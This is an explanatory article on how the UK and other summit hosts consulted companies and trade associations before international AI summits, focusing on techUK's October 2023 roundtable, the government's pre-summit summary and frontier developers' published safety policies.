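# How governments consult industry before international AI summits

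## AI summits, trade associations and roundtables

At international AI summits, governments discuss how to handle the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, joined by companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom held the first in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each held one since. Before every summit, the host government has asked companies and trade associations what the meeting should do, and many of those conversations were private.

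### The summits and their results

The series has five members, counting the one now in preparation:

- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023 (AI Safety Summit; host: United Kingdom)
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit; hosts: South Korea and the United Kingdom)
- Paris, 10–11 February 2025 (AI Action Summit; host: France)
- New Delhi, February 2026 (AI Impact Summit; host: India)
- Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 (Geneva AI Summit; host: Switzerland)

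The Geneva dates come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the summit series as "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance".

At a summit, governments sign a declaration, companies sometimes add promises, and experts may write a report. None of these documents is legally binding. At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI. A minister told the UK Parliament that the UK had also commissioned a scientific report on those risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In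 Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a further declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and ministers agreed a separate statement the next day. Also in Seoul, 16 companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about risk thresholds and safety frameworks. More organisations had joined them by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

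The two most recent declarations have more signatories but fewer specifics. Sixty-one countries joined the Paris statement, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, described a leaked draft of the statement as vague and lacking firm commitments. In New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it listed several voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. Switzerland also wants the Geneva summit to produce a joint declaration, which governments would develop further in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates is due to host, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

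No treaty or permanent organisation governs the AI summits. The host has usually decided whom to invite and what to discuss, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford policy memo (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). Eighteen months later, in an update with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal structures, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat. Each host therefore also decides whom to consult beforehand, how to consult them, and how much of the consultation to publish.

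### Frontier AI

The UK government used the term "frontier AI" to set the scope of the 2023 summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's official introduction to the event, defines it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials said they built on definitions already used by civil society and companies. Because the definition compares models with "today's most advanced models", a model that met it in 2023 would not meet it now.

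Officials singled out two dangers: misuse, such as using a model to help prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions. They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to national policy. This scope affected consultation because very few companies build models of this kind. In their memo, Velasco and Martinet put the number of leading companies and laboratories at "only a handful", whereas a trade association may represent a thousand firms.

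### What a trade association does

Companies join and fund trade associations to represent them to government. The money comes mainly from subscriptions, and larger members usually pay more. In return, members get early news of policy, meetings with officials, and collective representation with more influence than a small firm has alone. Associations also report back to members after summits. techUK (2026), for example, published a guide to the outcomes of the New Delhi summit within days of its end. The Swiss membership body digitalswitzerland told its network in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* that, as an official partner, it could contribute directly to shaping the summit.

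techUK is the British example that matters most here. Its head of data analytics, AI and digital identity, Katherine Holden, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on 17 October 2023, the day of techUK's own pre-summit roundtable. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she called techUK the largest technology trade association in the UK. It had around 1,000 members, from companies in the FTSE 100 index to start-ups, and about two thirds of them were small or medium-sized firms. Given how few companies develop frontier models, nearly all of techUK's members must have been doing something else: selling software, running data centres, building products on other people's models, or using them.

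To arrive at one opinion, a trade association's staff typically put a question or a draft to the members, often through working groups, and write down what most of them can accept. Where members disagree, the staff can choose wording general enough to cover both sides, report the split openly, or leave the matter out. Holden's evidence gives some idea of the results. Asked about the powers of existing regulators, she said, "having consulted our members", that many of them already had enough power over large language models, though perhaps too little capacity. She was firm that members wanted the central body that was to coordinate the regulators to be independent of ministers and the electoral cycle. But techUK was "not too prescriptive" about which part of government should watch for emerging risks, as long as somebody did it and everyone knew who. An outsider cannot tell whether members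 disagreed about that or simply did not mind.

Some disagreements, such as how much AI developers should disclose, go deeper than where to put a government function. Another witness at the hearing, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, described a financial company whose customer chatbot runs on another developer's model. The company answers to its regulator for what the chatbot does, but it may find it very difficult to learn how the model was built unless the law supports its request. Such a company has a reason to want more disclosure, while the developer has a reason to want less. If both belong to the same association, its agreed position is likely to be vaguest on disclosure, a subject of great interest to a government preparing a summit on frontier AI.

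### The steps of a consultation

The host of a summit usually begins by publishing what it wants from the event, as the UK government did in 2023. Its five objectives were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, measures that individual organisations should take, joint research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. People who came to the later meetings were therefore responding to an agenda that officials had already set. They could debate which measures companies should take, but anyone who thought the summit should be about employment instead had to challenge the published scope.

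Next, a partner body gathers the participants. The UK limited the summit itself to around 100 people and worked with four outside organisations, including techUK, to hear from a wider group. Using a partner saves officials work and gives them a ready audience, but it also gives the partner some say in who is invited. Officials or ministers then attend and listen. Afterwards the host or the partner may publish a read-out, a summary of the meeting that usually doesn't attribute views to named participants. In 2023 the UK government promised that there would be a read-out and that the results of the workshops would "feed directly into the summit planning".

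Finally, the host drafts the summit's texts. It normally works on the agenda with technical experts and others, as Velasco and colleagues describe, and makes the final decision on it. A declaration, however, also needs the agreement of the other governments that sign it. Before the Paris summit, the United States insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations, according to a *Times* report relayed by RUSI. A suggestion from a roundtable therefore has to be accepted by the host's drafters and then by foreign diplomats, and a company that fails to persuade the host can still try to persuade its own government. This makes it hard to trace a sentence in a declaration back to a particular meeting. Company commitments are a simpler case, since the companies have to accept the wording.

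### Four channels

Association roundtables, where officials meet a group of member companies, are one of the four main ways governments have heard from industry. They give small firms a hearing that they would struggle to arrange themselves, and officials learn which views are common in the sector. However, they are unsuitable for discussing unreleased models because competitors are present.

Direct talks with a company suit that sort of subject better. In September 2023 the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began discussions with other countries and with leading frontier AI organisations. Such talks can go beyond collecting opinions. In a statement to the UK Parliament after the summit, the minister said the government had also worked with those organisations and encouraged them to publish their safety policies.

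An open call for views invites anyone to write in. For the Geneva summit, ICT4Peace, an organisation that works on technology and peace, ran a call alongside a roundtable. It had received 55 submissions by the time of its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), 52 of them with substantive answers to its questions. The roadmap warns that the submissions are not a statistically representative survey. The same is true of any open call, because only people who hear about it and have the time respond. The UK used a less formal version in October 2023, when Clifford took questions from the public on X and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, did so on LinkedIn.

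The remaining channel is an event that a university, think tank or association organises and the host government gives official status. In New Delhi, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held a closed-door dialogue on science, safety and society with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology designated it an official pre-summit event. This status shows that the government approved of the event, but it is little evidence that anyone in government used the results.

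The channels overlap. techUK's 2023 meeting was both an association roundtable and an official pre-summit event, and a large developer can attend its association's roundtable and also meet the minister alone. Other groups have fewer ways to be consulted. Donelan hosted a roundtable for civil society groups in 2023, and later summits offered such groups more occasions to take part. But the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes both technology companies and human rights organisations, concluded in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that actors outside government and business still had limited power over agendas and outcomes.

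### The Chatham House Rule

Many closed meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank for international affairs. The think tank adopted it in 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide for participants in the American research institute's events. In Chatham House's wording, participants are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. The Rule is meant to encourage candour, so that an official can admit doubts, or a company's policy director can depart from the company's line, without being named outside the meeting.

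Under the Chatham House Rule, anyone who attended a meeting may describe everything that was said, though people often mistake the Rule for a promise of secrecy. Chatham House holds stricter "off the record" meetings when the Rule gives too little protection. A closed meeting does not necessarily use the Rule, since it can exclude the press and still publish a guest list. ICT4Peace applied the Rule to both its roundtable and its open call, then published a report that set out themes and proposals without attributing any of them to a person.

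The Chatham House Rule withholds the fact most useful for judging industry's influence, which is the speakers' affiliations. A read-out can accurately report that "participants" preferred voluntary measures without revealing whether they were model developers, their customers or academics. The Rule also permits people to report what they heard but doesn't require them to.

### Why governments ask companies at all

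Governments consult companies partly because the companies know things that officials do not. Ostmann told the Lords committee that regilators had trouble getting documentation about large language models. Many of these models are available only through an interface that accepts questions and returns answers, so outsiders cannot inspect the models themselves. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, added that very few UK regulators had the powers to examine model developers, as opposed to the businesses using the models. The government had to ask companies for this information because it had little power to demand it.

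Companies are an imperfect source of information because they have an interest in how officials see the risks and do not fully know their own products. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government conceded that the capabilities of new models are hard to predict, "sometimes even to those building them". A government that relies on developers for its facts also needs a way to check them, which is largely why the UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

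The other reason to consult companies is that summits make no law, so companies must agree to whatever a summit asks of them. Velasco and colleagues argue that including the major developers brings technical knowledge and makes them more likely to carry out what a summit decides, whereas leaving them out would assert the authority of states but make the summit less effective in practice. This account of the trade-off is reasonable, though two of the memo's many authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the developers in question. Critics say that depending on companies' agreement invites regulatory capture, in which public policy comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to govern.

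Governments still need a company's consent after it has made a commitment. At Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK institute the agreed access, according to a *Politico* report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

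## The techUK roundtable and the other events before Bletchley Park, 2023

The UK government set its objectives for the Bletchley summit before it began holding official events about what the summit should do. It published them on 4 September, about eight weeks before the summit (UK Government, 2023). *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, a techUK notice to members, repeated the government's statement that the objectives drew on "initial consultation", but did not name anyone officials had consulted. techUK also promised a series of events to help work out what a good outcome for the summit would be.

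On 25 September the government announced four official pre-summit events, each with an outside partner. UKTN's *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit* (2023) quoted Donelan's promise to keep the public "informed and invested in shaping the direction we take". At least three of the four events were closed to the public. The dates and subjects in the table below come from the UK government's introduction to the summit, and the ministers' names come from a register of ministerial meetings kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024). Jonathan Berry was a junior minister in Donelan's department.

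| Date | Partner | Subject | Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Alan Turing Institute | UK strengths in AI safety; international collaboration | Donelan |
| 12 October | British Academy | AI for the public good | Berry |
| 17 October | techUK | Opportunities, risks and solutions in the tech sector | Donelan, Berry |
| 25 October | Royal Society | AI safety risks across scientific disciplines | Donelan, Berry |

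### The roundtable of 17 October

techUK and DSIT scheduled their joint roundtable for 10am to noon on a Tuesday, two weeks before the summit. Members could join in person or online. According to techUK's notice, they could use the meeting to present their own work, to point out where national or international cooperation would help, and to tell the government directly what a good summit outcome would be. Places were limited, and so many members wanted one that techUK stopped taking expressions of interest.

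DSIT's register confirms that the meeting took place and lists 134 names for it, including techUK's. Among them are the leading model developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, but not Anthropic. Most of the other companies used AI, sold services built on it or advised clients about it. They included nine law firms, the four largest accountancy firms, insurers, telephone companies, and the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman. The register also lists a Scottish minister, senior officials from Wales and Northern Ireland, and three company representatives who were non-executive directors of DSIT, which co-hosted the event.

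Very few of the names on the list come from outside business and government. One is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. The list includes no trade union or consumer organisation, which is unsurprising for a trade association's event. Ministers met some such groups separately. Berry, for example, met the consumer group Which? on 30 October.

The register does not show who spoke. With 134 names and two hours, each organisation would have had less than a minute, even if Donelan had said nothing, so either most of those present only listened or the meeting split into smaller groups. Berry's entry for that day suggests the latter. It lists techUK and 15 other organisations, among them Siemens, Huawei, Lloyds and Amazon, all of which also appear in Donelan's list. He may have led or joined one table while Donelan addressed the whole room, though the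 register gives no reason for the difference.

The day before members met, AI News' *UK reveals AI Safety Summit opening day agenda* (2023) reported the programme for the summit's first day. Members could still suggest what ministers should say in the sessions, but it was late to propose different sessions.

### What was said in the room

techUK does not appear to have published a read-out of the roundtable. Its page about the results of the summit, where techUK presents a conversation between Holden and the association's chief executive, Julian David, who attended Bletchley, has no account of it. By contrast, techUK (2024) did publish some of its members' views from the equivalent event before the Seoul summit.

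The only public record of the discussion seems to be a remark Holden made that afternoon to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Featherstone had asked about the AI White Paper, the government's March 2023 plan to have existing regulators apply common principles to AI. It set deadlines for tasks such as issuing initial guidance to regulators within six months, and she wanted to know when the six months had started. Birtwistle replied that the arrival of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, had slightly disrupted the work, and that he expected a new road map. Holden agreed. "We had an event with the Secretary of State this morning," she said, adding that Donelan had said further details would follow by the end of the year.

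Holden did not name the event but was very likely describing the roundtable, which was due to end at noon on the same day. DSIT's register lists only one other meeting for Donelan on that date, with Yoshua Bengio.

If so, the only surviving remark from a meeting intended to collect industry's views is one the minister made to industry. Companies that attended learned when to expect the next step in domestic regulation, a subject outside the summit's scope. This gave them a small advantage for two weeks at most, because on 31 October the UK government said publicly that it would respond to the White Paper consultation later in the year. The date was also wrong, since Donelan (2024) did not announce the response until 6 February 2024.

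Holden presented techUK's positions to the committee about three and a half hours after the roundtable was due to end. Members had probably argued for something similar that morning, though her evidence doesn't prove it. She supported the White Paper but said it would work only if regulators received more money, which techUK hoped to see in the Autumn Budget. She also wanted an in-depth central review of the risks of large language models before regulators received new powers. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up to evaluate advanced models, could do much of that research.

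An earlier meeting is better documented. On 4 September, the day the government published its ambitions for the summit, techUK held a roundtable with the Institute of Directors, a membership body that published the main points (IoD, 2023). Participants thought that the UK's flexible approach to regulation could give it a competitive advantage, and that the EU's AI law could become outdated because it depended on a fixed definition of AI. They worried about a "missing middle" of small and medium-sized firms that were falling behind in adopting AI because they lacked skills, data, computing power and funding. One participant wanted the government's frontier taskforce to have deeper technical capacity, and there was also a call for more clarity about how it would spend its initial £100 million.

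According to the IoD's account, participants at the September meeting also said that regulators should work with standards bodies to ensure that developers explain how they trained and tested their models and whether they had tried to reduce bias. This suggests that members who buy AI were willing to press for openness, at least in a meeting shared with an organisation of directors from every kind of business. Only those in the room can know whether they repeated the request on 17 October, when Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta were invited.

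Only the remarks about the taskforce dealt specifically with frontier models. The rest concerned adoption, definitions, legal certainty and the capacity of regulators. These subjects matter to the many companies that use AI, but they have little to do with the misuse and loss-of-control risks the summit was to focus on.

### The call for case studies

Members who missed the roundtable could still contribute in writing. techUK's *Call for case studies ahead of the Global AI Safety Summit!* asked for examples of how industry was "effectively managing and addressing potential risks" from recent AI, including frontier models, and for positive examples of AI already in use. The deadline was 20 October, three days after the roundtable. techUK promised to pass the best examples to DSIT officials and promote them on its website.

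Officials can learn things from case studies that they cannot get from a two-hour meeting, such as which tests a company runs before it releases a product and who has the authority to stop a release. However, the call was for examples of risks that companies were managing effectively, so a company with a near miss or an unsolved problem had no reason to reply, and techUK then chose the best submissions. Officials who took the case studies as a sample of industry practice would have overestimated how well companies were handling risk. The case studies were more useful as a list of methods that other firms might copy, which was relevant to the summit's objective on measures for individual organisations.

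### The wider programme

The early version of the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed only the four official events. Officials later added a note that DSIT, its partners and other departments had held more because interest was high. By 31 October the government counted 24 events, most attended by a minister. It also named two more partners: the Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution, the national standards body.

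The government did not publish a list of the 24 events, but some can be identified from DSIT's register. On 18 October another DSIT minister, Paul Scully, discussed AI policy with about two dozen organisations, mostly AI start-ups such as Synthesia and Stability AI. The Founders Forum also took part, so this was probably the event held in partnership with it. On 25 October Donelan attended three events: the Royal Society's workshop, a roundtable with eight venture capital firms and Matt Clifford, and another with leaders from ten think tanks, including the Tony Blair Institute, the Adam Smith Institute and Demos.

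The government also mentioned a business roundtable with chief executives and senior leaders from firms that develop or use AI. No entry in the register clearly matches it. It may have taken place before October, when the register begins, or another department may have hosted it.

The Royal Society's workshop was by invitation only and brought together senior scientists from universities and industry. The Royal Society's *Science x AI Safety* said the information gathered would "shape discussions held at the Summit" and contribute to the society's own report on AI in science. The workshop took place a week before the summit, after the opening day's agenda had been published, so it could have influenced the summit only through the briefing of participants.

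British diplomats also consulted people abroad. On 17 October, the same day as techUK's roundtable, the British Embassy in Manila brought together AI leaders from Philippine business, universities and government. According to the UK Government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*, they identified training, data literacy, transparency and knowledge exchange as priorities, which became part of the Philippines' objectives for the summit. The Manila meeting therefore helped the Philippines prepare its position, whereas the London events were meant to inform the UK's. It is unclear whether the embassy's roundtable was one of the 24, since the government said those were a way to hear "domestic voices".

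DSIT's register lists techUK at ministerial meetings on four days between 17 and 31 October, covering the summit, foreign investment, AI policy and emerging technology. Some of these meetings had dozens of guests, and a large trade association would meet ministers often in any year. Even so, techUK had several chances to repeat any point that was missed in a crowded roundtable. Ministers also met many companies individually that month.

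Anyone could attend the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events that ran alongside the summit. On 30 October, the British Academy and University College London held a free panel debate on AI and work, with speakers from PwC, the Publishers Association and the Institute for the Future of Work, and put the recording online. Donelan's register also lists the AI Fringe that day. However, the Fringe had no formal role in planning the summit, and the government had promised to use the results of other events, which the public could not see.

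### The British Academy's private roundtable

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held its official roundtable five days before techUK's. It was also private, but the academy published a summary without names. DSIT's register lists who was invited and the summary gives the themes discussed, though neither shows who said what. For the techUK meeting, only the guest list is public.

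Berry's entry for the academy's roundtable lists 29 names, about a fifth as many as Donelan's entry for the techUK roundtable. Most are universities, research bodies and charities, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Citizens Advice and the International Committee of the Red Cross. A few, such as the Publishers Association, represent business.

According to the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), participants challenged the summit's focus on speculative, long-term risks. They argued that this focus could make the public think the government was neglecting present risks, and so increase fear of AI. They asked for a broader view that included disinformation, fraud and the way biased models can reinforce existing inequalities. They cited genetically modified crops as a warning, because poor public engagement had caused a backlash against them.

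Participants also said that regulators needed expertise and the power to intervene quickly, and that rules should differ between sectors. They expected that few companies, most of them based outside the UK, would have the money and computing power to train large language models, so they wanted regulation to take account of the risk of monopoly. They asked for a clear policy on copyright and licensing to protect the creative industries.

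techUK's members might have agreed with much of this. They too wanted well-resourced regulators and a sector-by-sector approach, and three weeks after the summit techUK (2023) called for attention to "Here and Now" issues as well as frontier developments. The academy, however, put these views on record in October.

### The government's summary of 31 October

The UK government published its promised summary of the pre-summit events the day before the summit opened. It combines all the events into one account with four main themes: the opportunities of AI, the risks to society, international leadership and the role of regulation. It attributes almost every view to "some participants" or "event attendees", so a reader cannot tell whether a point came from techUK's roundtable, the Royal Society's workshop or a meeting with investors.

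The officials' summary of the events states that it reflects neither government policy nor a consensus. A view could appear because several people held it or because one person had offered a valuable insight, and the summary acknowledges that some views were left out. The events did not test whether participants agreed, and nobody had to provide evidence for a claim. The summary therefore records some of what participants said, but it is not a reliable measure of opinion.

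In the government's summary, officials wrote that participants "broadly agreed with the risks of frontier AI" that the summit would address. This claim is difficult to reconcile with the caveats. No event had tested for agreement, and the academy's roundtable had warned against giving those risks too much prominence. In place of that warning, the summary has the milder statement that participants "also highlighted additional potential risks", including disinformation, discrimination and job losses. Participants could accept that frontier risks were real while objecting to the emphasis on them, but the summary does not mention that anyone objected.

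#### What businesses wanted

Businesses suggested that the UK already led the world in deploying AI safely and that the summit was a chance to strengthen this position. This is the only view explicitly attributed to them. The same passage contrasts the UK with countries that had made little effort on safety and with others whose "perceived hardline approach" reduced the benefits of AI. It recommends regulation that rewards demonstrable safety, with industry backing and clear guardrails from government.

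Several unattributed requests closely resemble what techUK and its members were saying elsewhere. For example, participants supported regulating outcomes rather than particular technologies, because technical rules quickly become outdated. Holden praised the White Paper that same month for focusing on outcomes, and in September members had criticised the EU's law because its rules would quickly become outdated. The White Paper also used this language, so officials could have listened to companies, or companies could have learned which phrases officials liked.

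Businesses probably also made the requests for flexible regulation with certainty about the rules, technical standards developed under industry's lead but open to others, and clearer guidance on using data to train models. Some contributors also wanted the government to reduce public fear of AI by saying more about its benefits and using more of it in public services. Greater public-sector use would also mean more sales for the many techUK members that sell software to government.

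The summary includes only arguments for open-source AI, in which developers release a model for others to use and modify. Some participants believed that it would widen access and speed up innovation, and that most practical uses would come to rely on it. The summary omits an obvious objection for a summit on misuse, which is that a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. The techUK guest list included companies that had released models in this way, such as Meta and Stability AI, as well as OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed. The summary does not record whether they disagreed about open release at the roundtable.

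#### Rules that favour large firms

Some participants warned of regulatory capture, saying that complex regulation and compliance costs would give the largest technology companies, often based outside the UK, an advantage over start-ups and smaller firms.

Many of the costs of obeying a rule, such as hiring lawyers or documenting a system, do not grow in proportion to a company's size, so a rule that looks neutral takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. Large companies may therefore have a reason to welcome complicated rules, or even to lobby for them, because they keep competitors out.

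How far this argument applies to frontier AI depends on which companies the rules cover. A duty to test models before release that applied only to the most capable models would directly affect a few very large developers and hardly any start-ups. It might still affect small firms indirectly if developers raised their prices or restricted access. The argument is stronger against rules that cover every business using AI. Large companies that would like fewer rules can also use it to oppose regulation in the name of small ones.

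Not every small firm would gain from lighter rules. The IoD reported that members at the September roundtable recognised that well-considered regulation could give companies the confidence to adopt AI, especially the "missing middle", which cannot easily take the risk of being held liable when a system goes wrong. With clear rules, such a firm knows what it must do and what it can expect from its supplier. The government's summary mentions a general wish for certainty, but the only issue it lists for small firms is the cost of regulation.

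#### What the summary left out

Readers can check the government's account of one event against the British Academy's document. The government's summary includes the academy's points about monopoly power, the views of the public, the need for social scientists and the protection of intellectual property, but not its point that regulators need more expertise and stronger powers. The omission is notable because industry partly agreed with the academy. In September, techUK's members had called for better-resourced regulators, and on 17 October Holden asked for more funding. Officials may have thought the subject belonged in the White Paper response, although they included plenty of other points about domestic regulation.

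The summary also omits a request that the IoD and techUK had recorded eight weeks earlier, for developers to disclose how they train and test their models. Without a read-out from 17 October, it is impossible to know whether members or officials dropped it.

In the summary, officials concluded from participants' differing opinions and admitted doubts that there was no agreement about what frontier models could do or how dangerous they were. They recommended a synthesis of the world's research on these questions and thought the UK was well placed to lead it. The government was already planning something similar, since the embassy in Manila had told readers before the summit to expect an expert report on the state of the science. Officials also answered concerns about present-day harms by promising that the new AI Safety Institute would examine bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological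 threats.

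## Direct talks with frontier AI companies before Bletchley Park

Alongside the events with techUK and other partners, the UK government held direct talks with a few companies that build frontier models. These talks began in May 2023, before any of the official events. By the end of the summit, they had led to written safety policies from seven companies and an agreement on testing new models.

### The Prime Minister's meeting in May 2023

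On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) at his office, according to Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*. Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, joined them. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the three men, lists what they discussed: risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", voluntary measures the companies were considering, and international cooperation on safety and regulation.

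The chief executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, the government team that later became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Over the summer, Sunak announced that three leading laboratories would give the taskforce access to their models, as Matt Clifford recalled in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). These were very probably the three laboratories that the chief executives led.

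Sunak and the chief executives did not mention a summit in their statement, although extreme risks, voluntary measures and international cooperation all became summit subjects. The overlap does not show who suggested them, since the G7 had already agreed that AI safety needed international work, but three developers had discussed these subjects with Sunak more than three months before the government published the summit's objectives.

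### Clifford and Black

On 10 August the government chose Clifford and Jonathan Black to lead preparations for the summit. They were to rally political leaders, AI companies and experts, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). Black had been deputy national security adviser and the UK's G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who prepares for summits on a leader's behalf. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that raised £130 million in 2022, as UKTN (2023) reported.

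Clifford knew the industry well enough to question developers about their plans, but he also earned his living from it. Two days before his government role ended, he told MPs that his day job was helping entrepreneurs build technology companies, "primarily in AI". Entrepreneur First backs new companies rather than large ones such as Microsoft, but an investor in AI start-ups still has an interest in how strictly a country regulates AI.

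In the week of 4 September the two men began talks with other governments and with what the UK government called "some frontier AI organisations". The government wanted the summit to cover how developers could put measures against risk into practice. There seems to be no public account of the talks with companies. When the committee's chair asked which points of the declaration and the summit's roundtables had been hardest to agree on, Clifford declined to describe negotiations or individual contributions. He instead named three unresolved questions: whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to copy, how broadly to define safety, and what to do about a market in which very few companies can afford to train such models.

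Another of Clifford's answers shows how much officials depended on companies' own accounts. An MP asked whether companies understood that bias was a risk. Clifford said that officials had spoken to Microsoft and Google, and that both companies were acutely aware of their responsibilities under existing law and took them seriously, "or at least that is what they tell us".

### The request for safety policies

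In September Michelle Donelan, who had succeeded Smith, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. The companies published them on Friday 27 October, five days before the summit. The UK government's press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) also lists Inflection.

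The request covered nine areas. Several concerned work inside the company, such as checking training data, protecting a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and "red teaming", which means attacking a model to find its faults. Others concerned how outsiders could report weaknesses, how people could recognise AI-generated material, how companies watched for misuse, what they told governments and users, and what research they did on risks.

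The remaining area was "responsible capability scaling". Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause its work. This is a greater commitment than describing current precautions, because the company may later have to delay a valuable product.

On the same day, the government published its own list of practices in the nine areas, which it described as a point of reference rather than mandatory policy. According to the UK government, officials had worked on the list with research institutes, civil society and companies, so industry helped write the standard that outsiders then used to judge companies. A minister later told Parliament that the companies had published their policies in response to this list (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).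 But the list and the policies came out together, so the companies must have been answering the September request or working from a draft.

### How outside researchers rated the policies

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the policies with the government's list in a review that appeared on the website of a Cambridge University research centre. They divided the list into 42 practices. A policy earned two points if it clearly met a practice, one if it might, and none if it failed, so the maximum score was 84. The 15 scorers included academics, regulation specialists and technical researchers, and at least two people checked every score.

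| Company | Score | Main weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Sharing information with governments; outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights; monitoring of misuse |

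Microsoft and OpenAI differed by about one point out of 84, which is too small to matter in a rapid review. Anthropic and Meta were about 29 points apart. Part of that gap reflects a disagreement about open release. Meta let others download its models, which left it less able to monitor misuse or withdraw a model. It could not have met some of the practices without changing how it released its models. Anthropic lost points because it apparently took a heading about training data to mean data from its users.

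None of the six companies met either of two practices: inviting outsiders to assess training data, and preparing for the worst cases of misuse, such as by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the practice was too vague.

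Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, published a harsher assessment, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). Soares, who wants an indefinite pause in progress towards AI smarter than humans, considered none of the policies close to adequate. The two left out Inflection because it had joined late. Like the Cambridge group, they put Anthropic at or near the top, with Amazon fifth and Meta last, but they placed OpenAI well above Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They judged whether the policies were good, whereas the Cambridge group had asked only whether the policies matched the government's list.

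Soares first ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind, whose answers seemed to him to dwell on bias. His colleague Gray, who had read the policies more closely, changed his mind by pointing out that DeepMind had explicitly mentioned the danger of someone using a model to make a biological weapon, while Microsoft had not mentioned biological or catastrophic risks at all. Gray also found that many answers gave a reviewer little useful information. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, but he doubted that the difference showed which was safer. He thought a meaningful assessment would have to include the companies' track records.

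The most important gap in 2023 was in scaling policies, which only Anthropic had published. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including all six in the table. Donelan's request may have helped, but the promise 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish such policies probably did more.

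### Policies compared with roundtables

At least five of the companies that published policies were also on the guest list for techUK's roundtable, where they were among more than 100 organisations discussing a very broad subject. Donelan sent her request only to developers and gave each of them the same nine headings, so readers could compare the answers.

Outsiders could also check the companies' written policies more easily than what people said at the pre-summit events. Officials did not require participants at the events to provide evidence, and the UK government summarised their views without names. If somebody from Microsoft said at the roundtable that the company managed its risks well, outsiders cannot now find or test the remark. Microsoft's written policy had the company's name on it, and by 31 October, four days after publication, reviewers had noticed that it relied on a scaling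 policy that OpenAI had not finished.

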